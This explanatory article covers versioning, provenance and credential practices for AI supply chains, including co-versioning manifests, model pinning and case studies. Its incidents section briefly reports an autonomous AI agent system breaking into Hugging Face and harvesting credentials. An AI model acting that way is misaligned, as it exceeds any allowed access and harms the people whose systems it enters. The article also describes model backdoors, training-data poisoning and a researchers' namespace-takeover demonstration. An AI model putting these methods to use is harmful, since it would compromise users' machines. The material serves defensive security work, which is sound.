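# Versioning, provenance tracking and credential management in AI software supply chains

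## What an AI supply chain contains and how it can fail

An AI supply chain consists of the software, data, models and services used to build and run an AI system, and the parties that supply them. Hardly any organisation makes all of these itself. A company that wants a chatbot usually downloads a model that someone else trained, runs it with software that outsiders maintain, and rents the computers. Each of those suppliers can change how the chatbot behaves, on purpose or by accident. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of eight countries, divides the chain into data, models, software, hardware and third-party services.

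Three practices aim to keep such a system secure and its makers accountable. Versioning records which exact parts belong together. Provenance tracking records where each part came from and what anyone did to it. Credential management controls the passwords, keys and tokens that let people or programs change a part or publish a new one.

### One chatbot, from raw data to deployment

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions from its manuals. The supply chain starts long before the company is involved, when a model developer collects text. Most of the text comes from websites, whose owners can edit a page at any time and so are the first people with some control over the chatbot. The developer copies the pages, removes duplicates and junk, and hires annotators to label good and bad answers. The result is a training dataset, the chain's first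 artifact, meaning a stored object that one step produces and another uses. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a data vendor or crawling service can change its methods without the developer seeing a new version number.

The developer also needs a tokenizer, a file whose vocabulary determines how text is split into numbered pieces. Training then adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, until its predictions come close to the examples in the data. Developers rarely write the code for this from scratch and instead use a framework such as PyTorch, which other people maintain. The training program periodically saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint, so that training can resume after a crash. The developer releases the last checkpoint and the tokenizer.

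The developer releases the files by uploading them to a registry, a service that stores and distributes artifacts. The registry's operator then has control over the files too. Hugging Face is the main registry for models, and PyPI for Python packages. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. The uploader may not be the trainer. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), distinguishes between the two because a trainer might not trust the uploader.

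The appliance company's hardware is too small for the original model, so it downloads a quantized copy. A hobbyist made this smaller file by storing the weights at lower precision, then uploaded it under nearly the same name. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider the lost precision too small to cause wrong predictions. Cesarano and Monperrus disagree, at least for tasks that need precise numerical reasoning or sit near a decision boundary. It is safer to plan around the second view. Under either view, the quantized file is a new artifact, made by the hobbyist rather than the original model's developer.

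The company adds parts of its own. It trains the model further on old support conversations, which produces an adapter, a small file of extra weights. The adapter works properly only with the exact base checkpoint used to train it. The company also cuts the manuals into passages, uses a second downloaded model (an embedding model) to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and stores the lists in a searchable index. An engineer writes a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each customer's question, and configures a filter for unwanted answers.

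In the last step, packaging, a build pipeline automatically assembles the release. It fetches packages from PyPI and combines them with the company's code in a container image, a bundle of software that runs on any suitable server. A cloud provider supplies the server and its drivers. Logs of customers' conversations may be used in the next round of training.

The company's staff wrote the manuals, the prompt, some settings and a little code. Outsiders made nearly everything else, and they can replace much of it without the company doing anything.

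### Why nobody can review weights like code

Cesarano and Monperrus separate symbolic artifacts, such as prompt templates and training scripts, from trained ones, such as model weights. A competent person can work out what a symbolic artifact does by reading it, which is not possible with weights. An engineer who compares two versions of a script can see which lines changed, but comparing two checkpoints shows only a mass of changed numbers, not which answers will differ.

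Testing only partly fills the gap. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare a model to a program whose behaviour people can observe on only a small fraction of possible inputs. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in the input, so a test without that trigger will miss it. A suspicious buyer also cannot repeat the training and compare the files, as is sometimes possible with ordinary software, because two runs of the same training job produce different weights. The buyer therefore has to rely on whatever the makers recorded about how they produced the checkpoint.

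Datasets have a milder version of the same problem, since a person can read any single record but not a few billion of them. Chaudhuri and colleagues add that teams often clean, copy and extend a dataset without giving it a new version number.

### How much software lies underneath

Listing the software that makes and runs artifacts like the chatbot's would take more than the one page needed to list the artifacts themselves. In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus measured this software for a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. They listed the functions that an AI system's software must perform, such as orchestrating training or storing an index, and used a large language model to help propose candidates for each. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They checked that every function had at least one project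 and fixed each project at one released version. The stack is representative but not exhaustive.

The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and name 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Those packages have their own dependencies, which lead to 11,508 transitive packages and another 309 million lines, for a total of about 392 million. Choosing these projects therefore brings in nearly four lines of unchosen code for every line in the projects themselves. Infrastructure such as container and monitoring software accounts for 51 million of the projects' own lines. Because this infrastructure is shared, an attacker who gets into one component may reach data preparation, training and serving together.

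The total is too low in some respects because it leaves out the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects, as well as components such as graphics drivers that load only when the system runs. For the appliance company it is probably too high, since the company would run only part of such a stack itself and its suppliers would run the rest. Lines of code also don't measure how dangerous the code is. But no user will read anything close to this much code before using it, so users have to rely on checks and records to decide whether to trust it.

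### Hashes, signatures and credentials

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* adds that a simple checksum catches accidental errors, but a cryptographic hash must also withstand deliberate attempts to find two files with the same hash. If the company's download has the hash that the uploader published, it is an exact copy of the uploader's file.

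A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key or identity approved a given file. A hash alone does not tie the file to anyone. NCSC New Zealand warns that signature and hash checks verify data only against its source and do not cover changes made before publication.

A credential is a password, key or token that lets a person or program act on a system. Build pipelines tend to hold many of them; Cesarano and Monperrus list credentials for package registries, model registries, container registries and live servers. A valid token works for anyone who has it, including a thief. The remedy after a theft is therefore to revoke the credential so that it stops working, since deleting the leaked copy does not disable the thief's copy.

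### Six kinds of failure

Six kinds of failure matter for the three practices, and one of them can happen without an attacker. Several have well-known precedents in ordinary software. *Supply chain threats* collects these precedents as part of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for protecting software from tampering.

1. An altered or swapped file. Somebody changes an artifact after its release, or replaces it in storage or on the way to the user. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign used GGUF, a file format for models that people run on their own machines, and its operators published the files first and altered them later. Five in 3.27 million is a low rate, though a scan in November cannot count what Hugging Face had already taken down. The publisher made the change in this case,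 so a signature from that publisher would have been no protection. A hash noted at the first download would have exposed the change, but the malware already lay dormant in the earlier version.

2. A poisoned input. Somebody plants harmful material in a dataset or a base model, and others build on it in good faith. Every later file is exactly what its maker meant to release, and every hash matches. Small amounts can be enough: Cesarano and Monperrus cite an experiment by Carlini and Terzis in which contaminating 0.01% of a training corpus sufficed to install a backdoor.

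3. A compromised build system. The attacker gets into the machinery that produces releases, and the official product comes out bad. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, an implant on the build platform inserted malicious behaviour during each build, as SLSA describes. The result was backdoors in the networks of thousands of companies and the US government. For a model, the training cluster is the build system. Its output can carry a perfectly genuine signature, because the genuine system made it.

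4. An impersonated publisher. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository on Hugging Face that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with the description copied almost word for word and a program that stole passwords. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, figures that were almost certainly inflated. Nobody had touched OpenAI's own files. The users' mistake lay in choosing the wrong repository, and the popularity that might have reassured them was probably fake.

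5. Stolen credentials or models. A thief with a publishing token can act as its owner. A thief with unreleased weights has a copy that no revocation will bring back. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that July in which an autonomous AI agent system got in through a malicious dataset and harvested credentials. OpenAI later revealed that its own models were involved, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, in a statement it issued while still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The software-testing service Codecov fared worse. In the case that SLSA records, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which users downloaded directly, and the theft became a swapped file.

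6. An unnoticed change with no attacker. Suppose the appliance company rebuilds its index with a newer embedding model, tightens the answer filter and edits the prompt, all within two weeks, and the answers get worse. Cesarano and Monperrus work through nearly this case. Nothing crashes, and the dashboards for speed and errors look healthy. The team may hear of the problem only from customers' complaints, and then has to work out which change caused it.

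Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish attacks from vulnerabilities, which are unintended flaws in legitimate software. Vulnerabilities also create a need for records. The Log4Shell flaw was in a Java component that could be as many as twelve layers of dependencies deep in a product, so owners first had to find out whether they had the component. A software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components, helps with that search. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft argues that ordinary lists may omit training data and weights, and that AI systems need an extended version called an AI bill of materials.

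In principle, the three practices together address all six failures, though Cesarano and Monperrus find today's tools lacking in versioning, verifiability and traceability. Versioning should expose a swapped file or an unnoticed change and let the team return to the last combination that worked. Provenance tracking should let a user check that a file came from the expected maker by the expected process. It should also identify everything produced from a poisoned input or by a compromised build system. Credential management should let only a few people and programs publish or copy artifacts, for no longer than they need to, and should disable a stolen credential before the thief can do much with it.

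## Versioning models, data, code and dependencies together

Co-versioning means recording which versions of the model, data, code, configuration and dependencies belong together as one state. A team that does this can identify a past state of the whole system, compare it with the present one and restore it. Separate version histories may not be enough for this. A company could have one for every part of its chatbot and still not know which versions were running together on a given day.

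*Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, includes co-versioning among its patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems. The researchers drew the patterns from 205 academic items and 69 items from companies and other non-academic sources. They did not test how well each practice works, so the benefits in the catalogue are only expected.

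CSIRO's *Co-Versioning Registry* describes three levels of co-versioning. One links a model to its data, code and configuration within an AI component. For the chatbot, that means linking the adapter to the support conversations, training script and settings that produced it. Another links AI components to the ordinary software around them, such as the company's website and product database. The third applies only to federated learning, in which many participants train local models on their own data and a coordinator combines these into a global model. CSIRO's *Multi-Level Co-Versioning* points out that this repeats in every training round, and that the record has to link each global model to the local models combined to make it. With 100 participants and 50 rounds, that could mean 5,000 local models.

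Versioning components together differs from keeping backups, experiment logs or version numbers. A backup preserves files but doesn't record which of them worked together. An experiment log stores the settings, data references and results of a training run, but it usually leaves out anything added after training, such as the index, prompt and filter the chatbot needs. A version number such as 2.1 is a chosen label that usually covers one artifact, and the owner may be able to move it to a different file.

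### From hashes to a manifest

The basic mechanism takes four steps:

1. A program computes a hash of each artifact.
2. It writes the artifacts' names and hashes into a small text file, called a manifest.
3. It hashes the manifest. Any change to a checkpoint alters its line in the manifest, and so the manifest's own hash. One short string therefore identifies the whole assembly.
4. The team commits the manifest together with the code, usually in Git, the standard program for tracking changes to source code. A commit is a saved snapshot of a project. Git names each commit by a hash that covers every file in it, so a team using Git gets the third step for free.

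Some researchers already version these components together. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), a reproduction study of a decision-making model, every run wrote a manifest with a hash of the source code, the exact revisions of the model and dataset, the package versions, the hardware, the random seed and the command. The study also published a hash of the weights. A hash identifies a file's exact content, whereas a package version is a name that keeps referring to the same content only if the registry enforces that.

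A team can pin every package it uses directly and still get different software next month, because those packages may not pin their own dependencies. *MHub.ai* (2026), which describes a platform for medical imaging models, makes this point and considers container images as a remedy. A built image freezes the whole pipeline, but rebuilding it from the same recipe can bring in changed components, so the platform tests each model's output before every build. The appliance company should therefore record both the recipe and the hash of the finished image in its manifest.

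The software environment matters because an unchanged model can behave differently when that software changes. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a tool that stores a model's hash and the versions of relevant packages, then checks both before loading the model. In 14 controlled scenarios, it flagged the relevant package changes and ignored unrelated ones, but this was a small test by the tool's own developer, and the list of relevant packages is an approximation. The timings are more broadly useful. Checking a one-gibibyte file took about 3.3 seconds on the test machine. At that rate, a checkpoint a hundred times larger would take five or six minutes, which is short compared with the time needed to train or even download it.

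### How Git, DVC, lakeFS and MLflow divide the work

Git was designed for source code and handles huge data files poorly. DVC (Data Version Control) is a free tool that works around this. *ZnTrack* (2024) explains that DVC computes a hash for each file, puts only the hash into Git and keeps the file in separate storage. Given a commit, DVC uses the hash to find the matching data.

DVC also records how one file led to another. A user divides the pipeline into stages, such as preparing data and training, and declares what each stage reads and writes. DVC maintains a lock file, which in its documentation's example lists a stage's command, the hash of its input data, the value of a parameter, and the hashes and sizes of three outputs. On the next run, DVC compares the current state with the lock file and repeats only the stages whose declared inputs or definitions have changed. In a sample session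 on the Psychoinformatics code site, DVC skipped the unchanged data preparation, reran training and evaluation, and updated the lock file for the user to commit.

The documentation's example uses MD5 hashes. Researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a manifest meant to catch a hostile supplier needs a stronger hash function, such as SHA-256.

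lakeFS versions data at the level of the storage system. A commit in lakeFS is an unchangeable snapshot of a whole data repository, and creating a branch to experiment on does not copy the data. MLflow records training runs and keeps a registry of the resulting models. A walkthrough by lakeFS shows how the pieces can fit together: the team commits its datasets to lakeFS, registers the best model in MLflow, and saves its notebooks in Git next to a small file that holds the lakeFS commit reference. Anyone with the Git commit can then find the data.

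The team has to maintain these links itself, and a missing link can leave three good histories unconnected. Ownership of the tools has consolidated somewhat, with lakeFS (2025) announcing in November 2025 that it had acquired the DVC project. Other tools build on the same records. In *AIGen*, Pepe and D'Amici (2026) present a program that works on top of MLflow to generate an AI bill of materials, and say practical tools for this are still scarce.

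### One tested combination out of 1,024

If the company has four versions each of the chatbot's base model, adapter, embedding model, search index and prompt template, it can assemble 4⁵ = 1,024 different chatbots. If its engineers tested one of these combinations, they could not identify it from a list of approved versions for each artifact, because an untested combination can also consist entirely of approved versions.

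Most of the other combinations are untested and also contain mismatched parts. Suppose the company trained each adapter on a different version of the base model and built each index with a different version of the embedding model. Then only 4 of the 16 pairs of base model and adapter match, and only 4 of the 16 pairs of embedding model and index. With four possible prompts, that leaves 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations in which both pairs match. The other 960 contain at least one mismatch, and many of them would start up without an error.

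Now suppose an engineer upgrades the embedding model on a Thursday and forgets to rebuild the index. The manifests before and after might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Artifact | Tested release | Thursday's release |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| Adapter | 90b7 | 90b7 |
| Embedding model | a3f2 | d815 |
| Search index | 7e60 | 7e60 |
| Prompt template | 1b9d | 1b9d |
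| Manifest itself | c5a8 | 62ef |

The last row alone shows that Thursday's chatbot is not the one that was tested. The other rows narrow the search to the embedding model. An engineer who knows that the index depends on that model can see the probable cause of any bad answers without first investigating the prompt or the adapter.

To roll back, the engineer checks out the Git commit that holds the tested manifest, which also brings back the matching code. The versioning tool reads the hashes and fetches any file that differs, in this case only the old embedding model. A program then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest before the company redeploys the chatbot and repeats its tests. The company could instead keep the new embedding model and rebuild the index, but that new combination would need its own manifest and tests.

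A rollback works only if somebody kept the old files, so teams that use co-versioning still need backups. A rollback can also restore old packages with security flaws that later versions had fixed. The old release is a safe temporary fallback while the team looks for the cause of the problem, but the team shouldn't run it indefinitely.

The manifest also helps when several things change within a short time, as in the earlier case of a new index, a stricter filter and an edited prompt. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that a team needs to know which versions produced each response. The team could record this by logging the manifest's hash with every answer. It could then see whether complaints began with a particular release, and try undoing that release's changes one at a time.

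### Couplings that no package resolver checks

Ordinary software is partly protected against incompatible package versions. Each package declares which versions of other packages it accepts, and a program called a resolver selects versions that satisfy all the declarations, often recording the exact versions in a lockfile. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI systems also depend on couplings that nobody declares in this form, so a resolver cannot check them.

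For example, the adapter depends on its base model, and a search index similarly depends on its embedding model. The chatbot finds a passage by turning the customer's question into a list of numbers and looking for similar lists in the index. This comparison makes sense only if the same model produced both the question's list and those in the index. If the models differ, the search may still return passages, but less relevant ones.

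Tokenizers and weights also have to match. A tokenizer converts text into numbers, and the model learns during training what each number means. If number 4,711 stood for "kettle" in training but stands for "invoice" in the current tokenizer, the model will treat "invoice" as "kettle". Registries reduce this risk by distributing the tokenizer with the weights. A prompt and a model's output format are less tightly coupled. The company's code might expect a product number on the first line of each answer because the old model always put it there when given that prompt, but a new model might start with a greeting.

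Cesarano and Monperrus propose an AI lockfile that would pin every artifact and declare which adapter goes with which base model, which index with which embedding model, and which prompt with which output format. A plain manifest records that two versions ran together, whether or not they were compatible, while declared pairings would let a program reject a bad combination before deployment. The check would be simple for adapters and indexes, since the file could include the hash of the required model. Prompts are much harder to check because a hash cannot show whether a new model will keep to the old format, so the team has to run the model and inspect its output.

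*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, used a modest version of this approach. The researchers sent every model call behind the reported numbers through a function that checked a lock file and would not run if the file had no entry for the model's role. The entries recorded the provider's name for each model, the routing settings and the price, but not hashes of the weights, which customers of hosted models normally never see. The study also audited three commercial products whose vendors do not disclose the models inside, so the researchers could not pin those models in the lock file.

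A customer's lockfile cannot fully solve this problem. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A company that had tuned its prompts and filters to the earlier behaviour could restore its own files, but could return to the earlier model only if the provider still offered it. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore call for contracts that commit the provider to identifiable snapshots of the model it serves.

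### Training code on GitHub, weights on Hugging Face

The same gap appears between GitHub, where developers of open models often keep their training code, and Hugging Face, where they publish the weights. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) traced language models with at least 10,000 downloads to their GitHub repositories. This gave them 904 model variants in 325 families, each made up of the variants that share one GitHub repository. To see how closely activity on the two sites coincides, they compared the timing of about 140,000 commits on GitHub and 17,000 on Hugging Face, grouped into two-week periods.

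Activity began on GitHub in 56% of the families, which took an average of 15.82 days to follow up on Hugging Face, while families that began on Hugging Face took 22.35 days to follow up on GitHub. The most common of eight patterns, which the researchers call Disperse, accounted for 39.4% of families. In this pattern, activity on the two sites overlaps only partly, and one site often stays active after the other has gone quiet. Only 2.5% of families kept up frequent, well-aligned updates on both sites, with a lag of less than a day.

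Ajibode and colleagues summarise the 15.82 days as the time before changes on GitHub are reflected on Hugging Face. The study measured when activity occurred and did not trace whether a given change was carried over, so the figure is not a delivery time for bug fixes. For example, a corrected training script on GitHub followed by a new licence notice on Hugging Face could look like a successful update.

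The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound on the lack of coordination, but the figures may also overstate it, because many changes don't need to be copied from one site to the other. The researchers read 80 commits from periods when GitHub was active and Hugging Face had been inactive for at least three months, and most were changes that belonged on only one site, such as reorganised code.

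In March 2020 the developers of AraBERT, an Arabic language model, corrected how their training script on GitHub set the number of training steps. The weights on Hugging Face did not change until July, and nothing published with the new weights shows whether they reflect the correction. A manifest listing the code commit beside the hash of the weights would have shown this. A single version number would not have helped much, since a model's code, data and architecture can each change separately.

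### Cost and missing dependencies

CSIRO warns that co-versioning information is costly to collect and document, and that capturing every dependency is difficult. The cost looks manageable for a system like the chatbot. Computing hashes takes minutes, and most of the expense comes from storing old checkpoints and from the staff time needed to keep the links between tools working. CSIRO also notes that more detailed records are harder to search. This could matter a good deal in federated learning.

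Incomplete capture is the more serious drawback. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public DVC pipelines and compared each stage's declared dependencies with the code and configuration files it appeared to use. Of the 3,969 stages that ran a Python program, 54% had at least one undeclared dependency on code in the same project.

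An undeclared dependency can make the record wrong as well as incomplete. If a script changes but was never declared as a dependency, the change does not trigger DVC to rerun the stage, and the next commit pairs the new script with the old script's result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found that DVC's rule would have reused an outdated result in 3.3% of commits, and that 31% of pipelines had at least one such case. They checked 40 cases by hand and confirmed an undeclared dependency in 36, but the change plausibly affected the output in only 14. That suggests a material error in roughly 1.2% of commits.

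One of the affected pipelines estimates residential property values for the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its maintainers corrected a line in the script that calculates how fair and uniform the valuations are. They had not declared the script as a dependency, so DVC's standard command would have kept the statistics from before the correction. The replay found reuse of outdated results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, when the maintainers declared their scripts, and in none of the 141 commits afterward.

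When Mukhopadhyay and Nalla automatically added the code each stage imports to that stage's list of dependencies, outdated reuse fell from 3.3% to 0.4% of commits, while the share of stages that had to run again rose only from 16.6% to 18.4%. When changes to installed packages are also counted, even the improved rule reused a possibly outdated result in 10.5% of commits. Public repositories include many student and hobby projects, so a company's figures could be better or worse.

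Automation cannot recover what a supplier never recorded. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that some models on Hugging Face lack even a configuration file, and that standards for AI bills of materials call for information that repositories do not reliably contain. The appliance company can hash such a model, but it can't fill in the model's history. CSIRO's description of co-versioning as an end-to-end guarantee of provenance is therefore too strong. Co-versioning is still worth the effort for almost any system that customers use, because it makes diagnosis quicker and rollback dependable. A company can get both benefits from a record of its own system, even when its suppliers' records are incomplete.

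### A perfectly versioned system can still be malicious

Of the six kinds of failure, co-versioning most directly addresses unnoticed changes that involve no attacker. It also exposes an altered or swapped file if the company recorded the file's hash beforehand and checks it before loading the file. The manifest needs protection too, because Dhekne shows that an attacker who can replace both the model and an unprotected manifest can make the two agree. Adding a code that depends on a secret key stops outsiders from doing this, but anyone who holds the key can still forge a manifest, and an attacker can restore an old model with its genuine old manifest. The company should keep its manifests where the people and programs that upload models cannot rewrite them.

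The version record helps against a poisoned dataset or model only after somebody discovers the poisoning, when the company can look up which releases contained it. The same applies to a compromised build system or an impersonated publisher. The remedy for stolen credentials is revocation, although a manifest from before the theft gives the company a known state to compare against.

In all these cases the hash shows that a file has not changed, but it is no evidence that the file was ever safe. Dhekne notes that a model that was malicious when its user first recorded it will pass every later check. If the hobbyist's quantized copy already contained a backdoor when the appliance company downloaded it, the company's manifest will list the backdoored file correctly, and a rollback will restore it bit for bit.

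## Whether users fix the exact model version they depend on

A manifest lists the files that a company tested. Whether the next installation downloads the same files depends on how the company's code refers to them. Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, so a developer has three options:

- A name consists of an account and a model title, and leads to whatever the publisher currently offers.
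- A tag is a label such as "v1.0" or "latest". The publisher attaches it to one commit and can later move it to another.
- A commit hash identifies one saved state of the repository, and nobody can move it to a different one.

Pinning a model means using its commit hash. In Transformers, Hugging Face's main Python package for loading models, this takes one extra argument (the model and the shortened hash here are invented):

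```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "kettle-lab/chat-small",     # name
    revision="3f9c...e41b",      # tag or commit hash
)
```

Suppose the publisher uploads a model, tags it "v1.0" and later changes the repository. A computer that has never downloaded the model would then get the following:

| `revision` in the call | After the publisher uploads new weights | After the publisher also moves the tag | After a stranger takes over the account name |
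|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | New weights | New weights | The stranger's files |
| `"v1.0"` | Old weights | New weights | The stranger's files, if they carry the same tag |
| Commit hash | Old weights | Old weights | An error |

Hugging Face's Transformers library does not fix a model's version by default. According to its *Auto Classes* reference page, `revision` is set to "main", the repository's main branch, unless the developer changes it. The opening example in Hugging Face's *Loading models* gives only a model name. Code copied from that example will fail a check in Bandit, which scans Python code for security problems. Bandit's *B615* rule flags any download that identifies the model by name alone, by "main" or by a tag such as "v1.0.0", and accepts only a commit.

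A team that loads a model by name can find out afterward which version it received. According to an answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the download function first converts the requested revision into an exact commit. Transformers then passes that commit along so that later steps can use the same snapshot. Logging the commit with each release would help the team diagnose problems, but it would not stop the next installation from fetching a different version.

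### One commit hash may not cover everything

A program usually loads a model in several calls, one for the weights and others for parts such as the tokenizer or the image processor. Hugging Face documents a separate `revision` for configurations and for processors, each defaulting to "main". A developer who pins the weights but not the tokenizer could therefore get the mismatch described earlier.

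Some models also need custom code, which Transformers downloads from the repository and runs on the user's computer if the user allows it. An unpinned call is more dangerous for these models, since a changed file can do anything that the user's own programs can do. Hugging Face advises users to load such models from a specific commit, and its example uses a single hash for the weights and the code, which is enough when both are in the same repository. If the model's configuration refers to code in a different repository, the model's commit hash fixes the reference but not the code. The developer then also has to pin the code's version with a second setting, `code_revision`.

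A commit hash also does not keep the files available. If the publisher deletes the repository, the pinned call fails. The appliance company should keep its own copy of every model the chatbot needs, along with its hash.

### About one project in eight gives a version

Few developers add the extra argument. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 open-source projects and found a model version in only 47 (12%). They started with 28,575 GitHub repositories that load models from the Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub registries, kept those with at least 100 stars (roughly, users' bookmarks), and drew a random sample of 650, stratified by registry. After reading the README files, they excluded tutorials, toolkits and similar repositories, leaving 401 projects that used models for core functions such as generating images or answering questions.

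The share of projects that pin a model to a commit hash may be even lower, because Yasmin and colleagues also counted tags. However, a team that downloads a model once and works from its own copy has little need for a hash in the loading call. The sample is also weak evidence about companies' private code, where practice could be better or worse.

The data may also be out of date, since the dataset lists repositories that existed in July 2023 and the researchers collected the code in February 2024. Still, pinning had apparently not become more common by mid-2025. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in June and July 2025 and report that pinning was just as rare in their projects, though they give no percentage of their own.

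Yasmin and colleagues also checked where developers record the models they use. In 236 projects (58.9%), the models' names appeared only in the source code. Another 80 projects mentioned some of their models elsewhere, and 85 (21.2%) listed all of them in a README or configuration file. None of those files gave a version. Only 13.5% of projects with several models listed every model outside the code, compared with 29.5% of projects with a single model. A developer can usually find a project's ordinary package dependencies in one file, but checking whether it uses a particular malicious model may require reading the code and working out which model names it builds when it runs.

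Model names are a poor substitute for version identifiers. Of the 539 models in the projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied, only 86 had names that gave any sign of a version. Publishers also replace weights without changing the name. Koohjani and Costa (2025), in *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models*, cite an analysis of more than 52,000 models on Hugging Face in which 40.87% of updates to weight files were not reflected in the model's name.

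### Developers change models less often than packages

Banyongrakkul and colleagues also measured how often projects switch models, using a dataset of 4,988 releases from 323 GitHub repositories. They compared each release with the next, starting from when a project first used a model, which gave them 2,814 transitions. The set of models changed in 406 of these (14.4%), while the set of software libraries changed in 1,073 (38.1%).

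Of 1,426 model changes, 89% added a model or a new use of one, 8% removed one and 3% replaced one with another. Some models were added only for testing. Among the changes for which developers gave a reason, about a third were made to fill gaps in testing. One project, for example, added multilingual models to check how its software split text in nine African languages.

The researchers tracked models by name, so they could not see an update that kept the same name. These figures are therefore not evidence that models are stable dependencies. For libraries, the researchers did count version updates, which made up 39% of all library changes. The comparison between models and libraries is therefore uneven, and it also does not adjust for how many of each a project has.

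The missing updates matter most for projects that don't pin a model version. When a publisher uploads new weights under an old name, those projects can receive a different model without anyone editing code or issuing a release. The 14.4% is better understood as the rate at which developers deliberately changed their models, since the study doesn't show how often publishers replaced the weights of models already in use.

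### When an account name gets a new owner

A model's name can also keep working after someone other than the original publisher takes it over. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, the account's name became available again. A stranger could register it, create a model with the old title and receive every download request that still used the old name.

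If the publisher deleted the account without moving the model, downloads fail until a stranger takes over the name and recreates the model, so users have a chance to notice. The risk is greater if the publisher transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, for example after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working and users have no reason to edit their code. The redirect stops as soon as a stranger registers the old account name, and the same requests then go to the stranger's files without interruption.

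Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both catalogues still listed models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each platform, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with a backdoor, code that opens remote access to the computer running the model. When they deployed the listed models, they gained access to a container with limited scope on Google's platform and obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint on Microsoft's. They removed the backdoor afterward. Google had marked the model as verified for deployment, but that label evidently did not depend on who owned the account.

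Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source repositories, some of them popular, that referred to models under names open to re-registration. It doesn't say what share of all repositories this is, and it reports no case of a criminal using the method. Its parent company sells security assessments, which is a reason to be careful with the article's more dramatic wording, but the demonstrations are hard to dispute.

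Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans its catalogue daily and blocks the deployment of models whose publishers have disappeared, but this does not protect developers who download models directly from Hugging Face. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in their September 2025 article they report no fix by either company and warn that the risk remains.

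A registry can solve much of this by never making a used name available again. When an account changes its name, GitHub permanently retires the old names of its public container images, but only those with more than 5,000 downloads. A small company may depend just as heavily on a less popular image.

Users can protect themselves without waiting for the registry by pinning a model to a commit hash. The stranger's repository does not contain the pinned commit, so the download fails and the user finds out that something is wrong. Saraf and Balassiano recommend such pins and, for sensitive systems, a scanned copy in storage that the company controls. They also advise searching the code for references to models, including in default settings and comments, where old names tend to survive.

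### Hosted models have snapshots but no hashes

A customer of a hosted model queries it on the provider's servers and never receives the weights, so the customer has no file to copy or hash. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that such a customer cannot return to the old model after an unwelcome update because "no version selector exists" and the provider has stopped serving it. Their example is the fall in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers, mentioned earlier.

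The example contradicts the first part of the claim. It comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared GPT-4's March and June snapshots. OpenAI offered both to developers under dated names, gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-0613, while the plain name "gpt-4" worked like a movable tag and switched from the first to the second. A developer who had chosen gpt-4-0314 could have kept the March model for a while.

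The test also drew criticism. Every number in its first version was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried composite numbers as well and found that the March model mostly answered "prime" and the June model mostly "not prime". They interpreted this as a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of mathematical skill. Chen and colleagues then added as many composite numbers as primes, which produced the figures of 84% and 51%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on such a test, so the June result fits the critics' explanation quite well. The test is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable, but better evidence that behaviour can change sharply between versions, which is a problem for a company whose software depends on the old behaviour, whether or not the model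 has become less capable.

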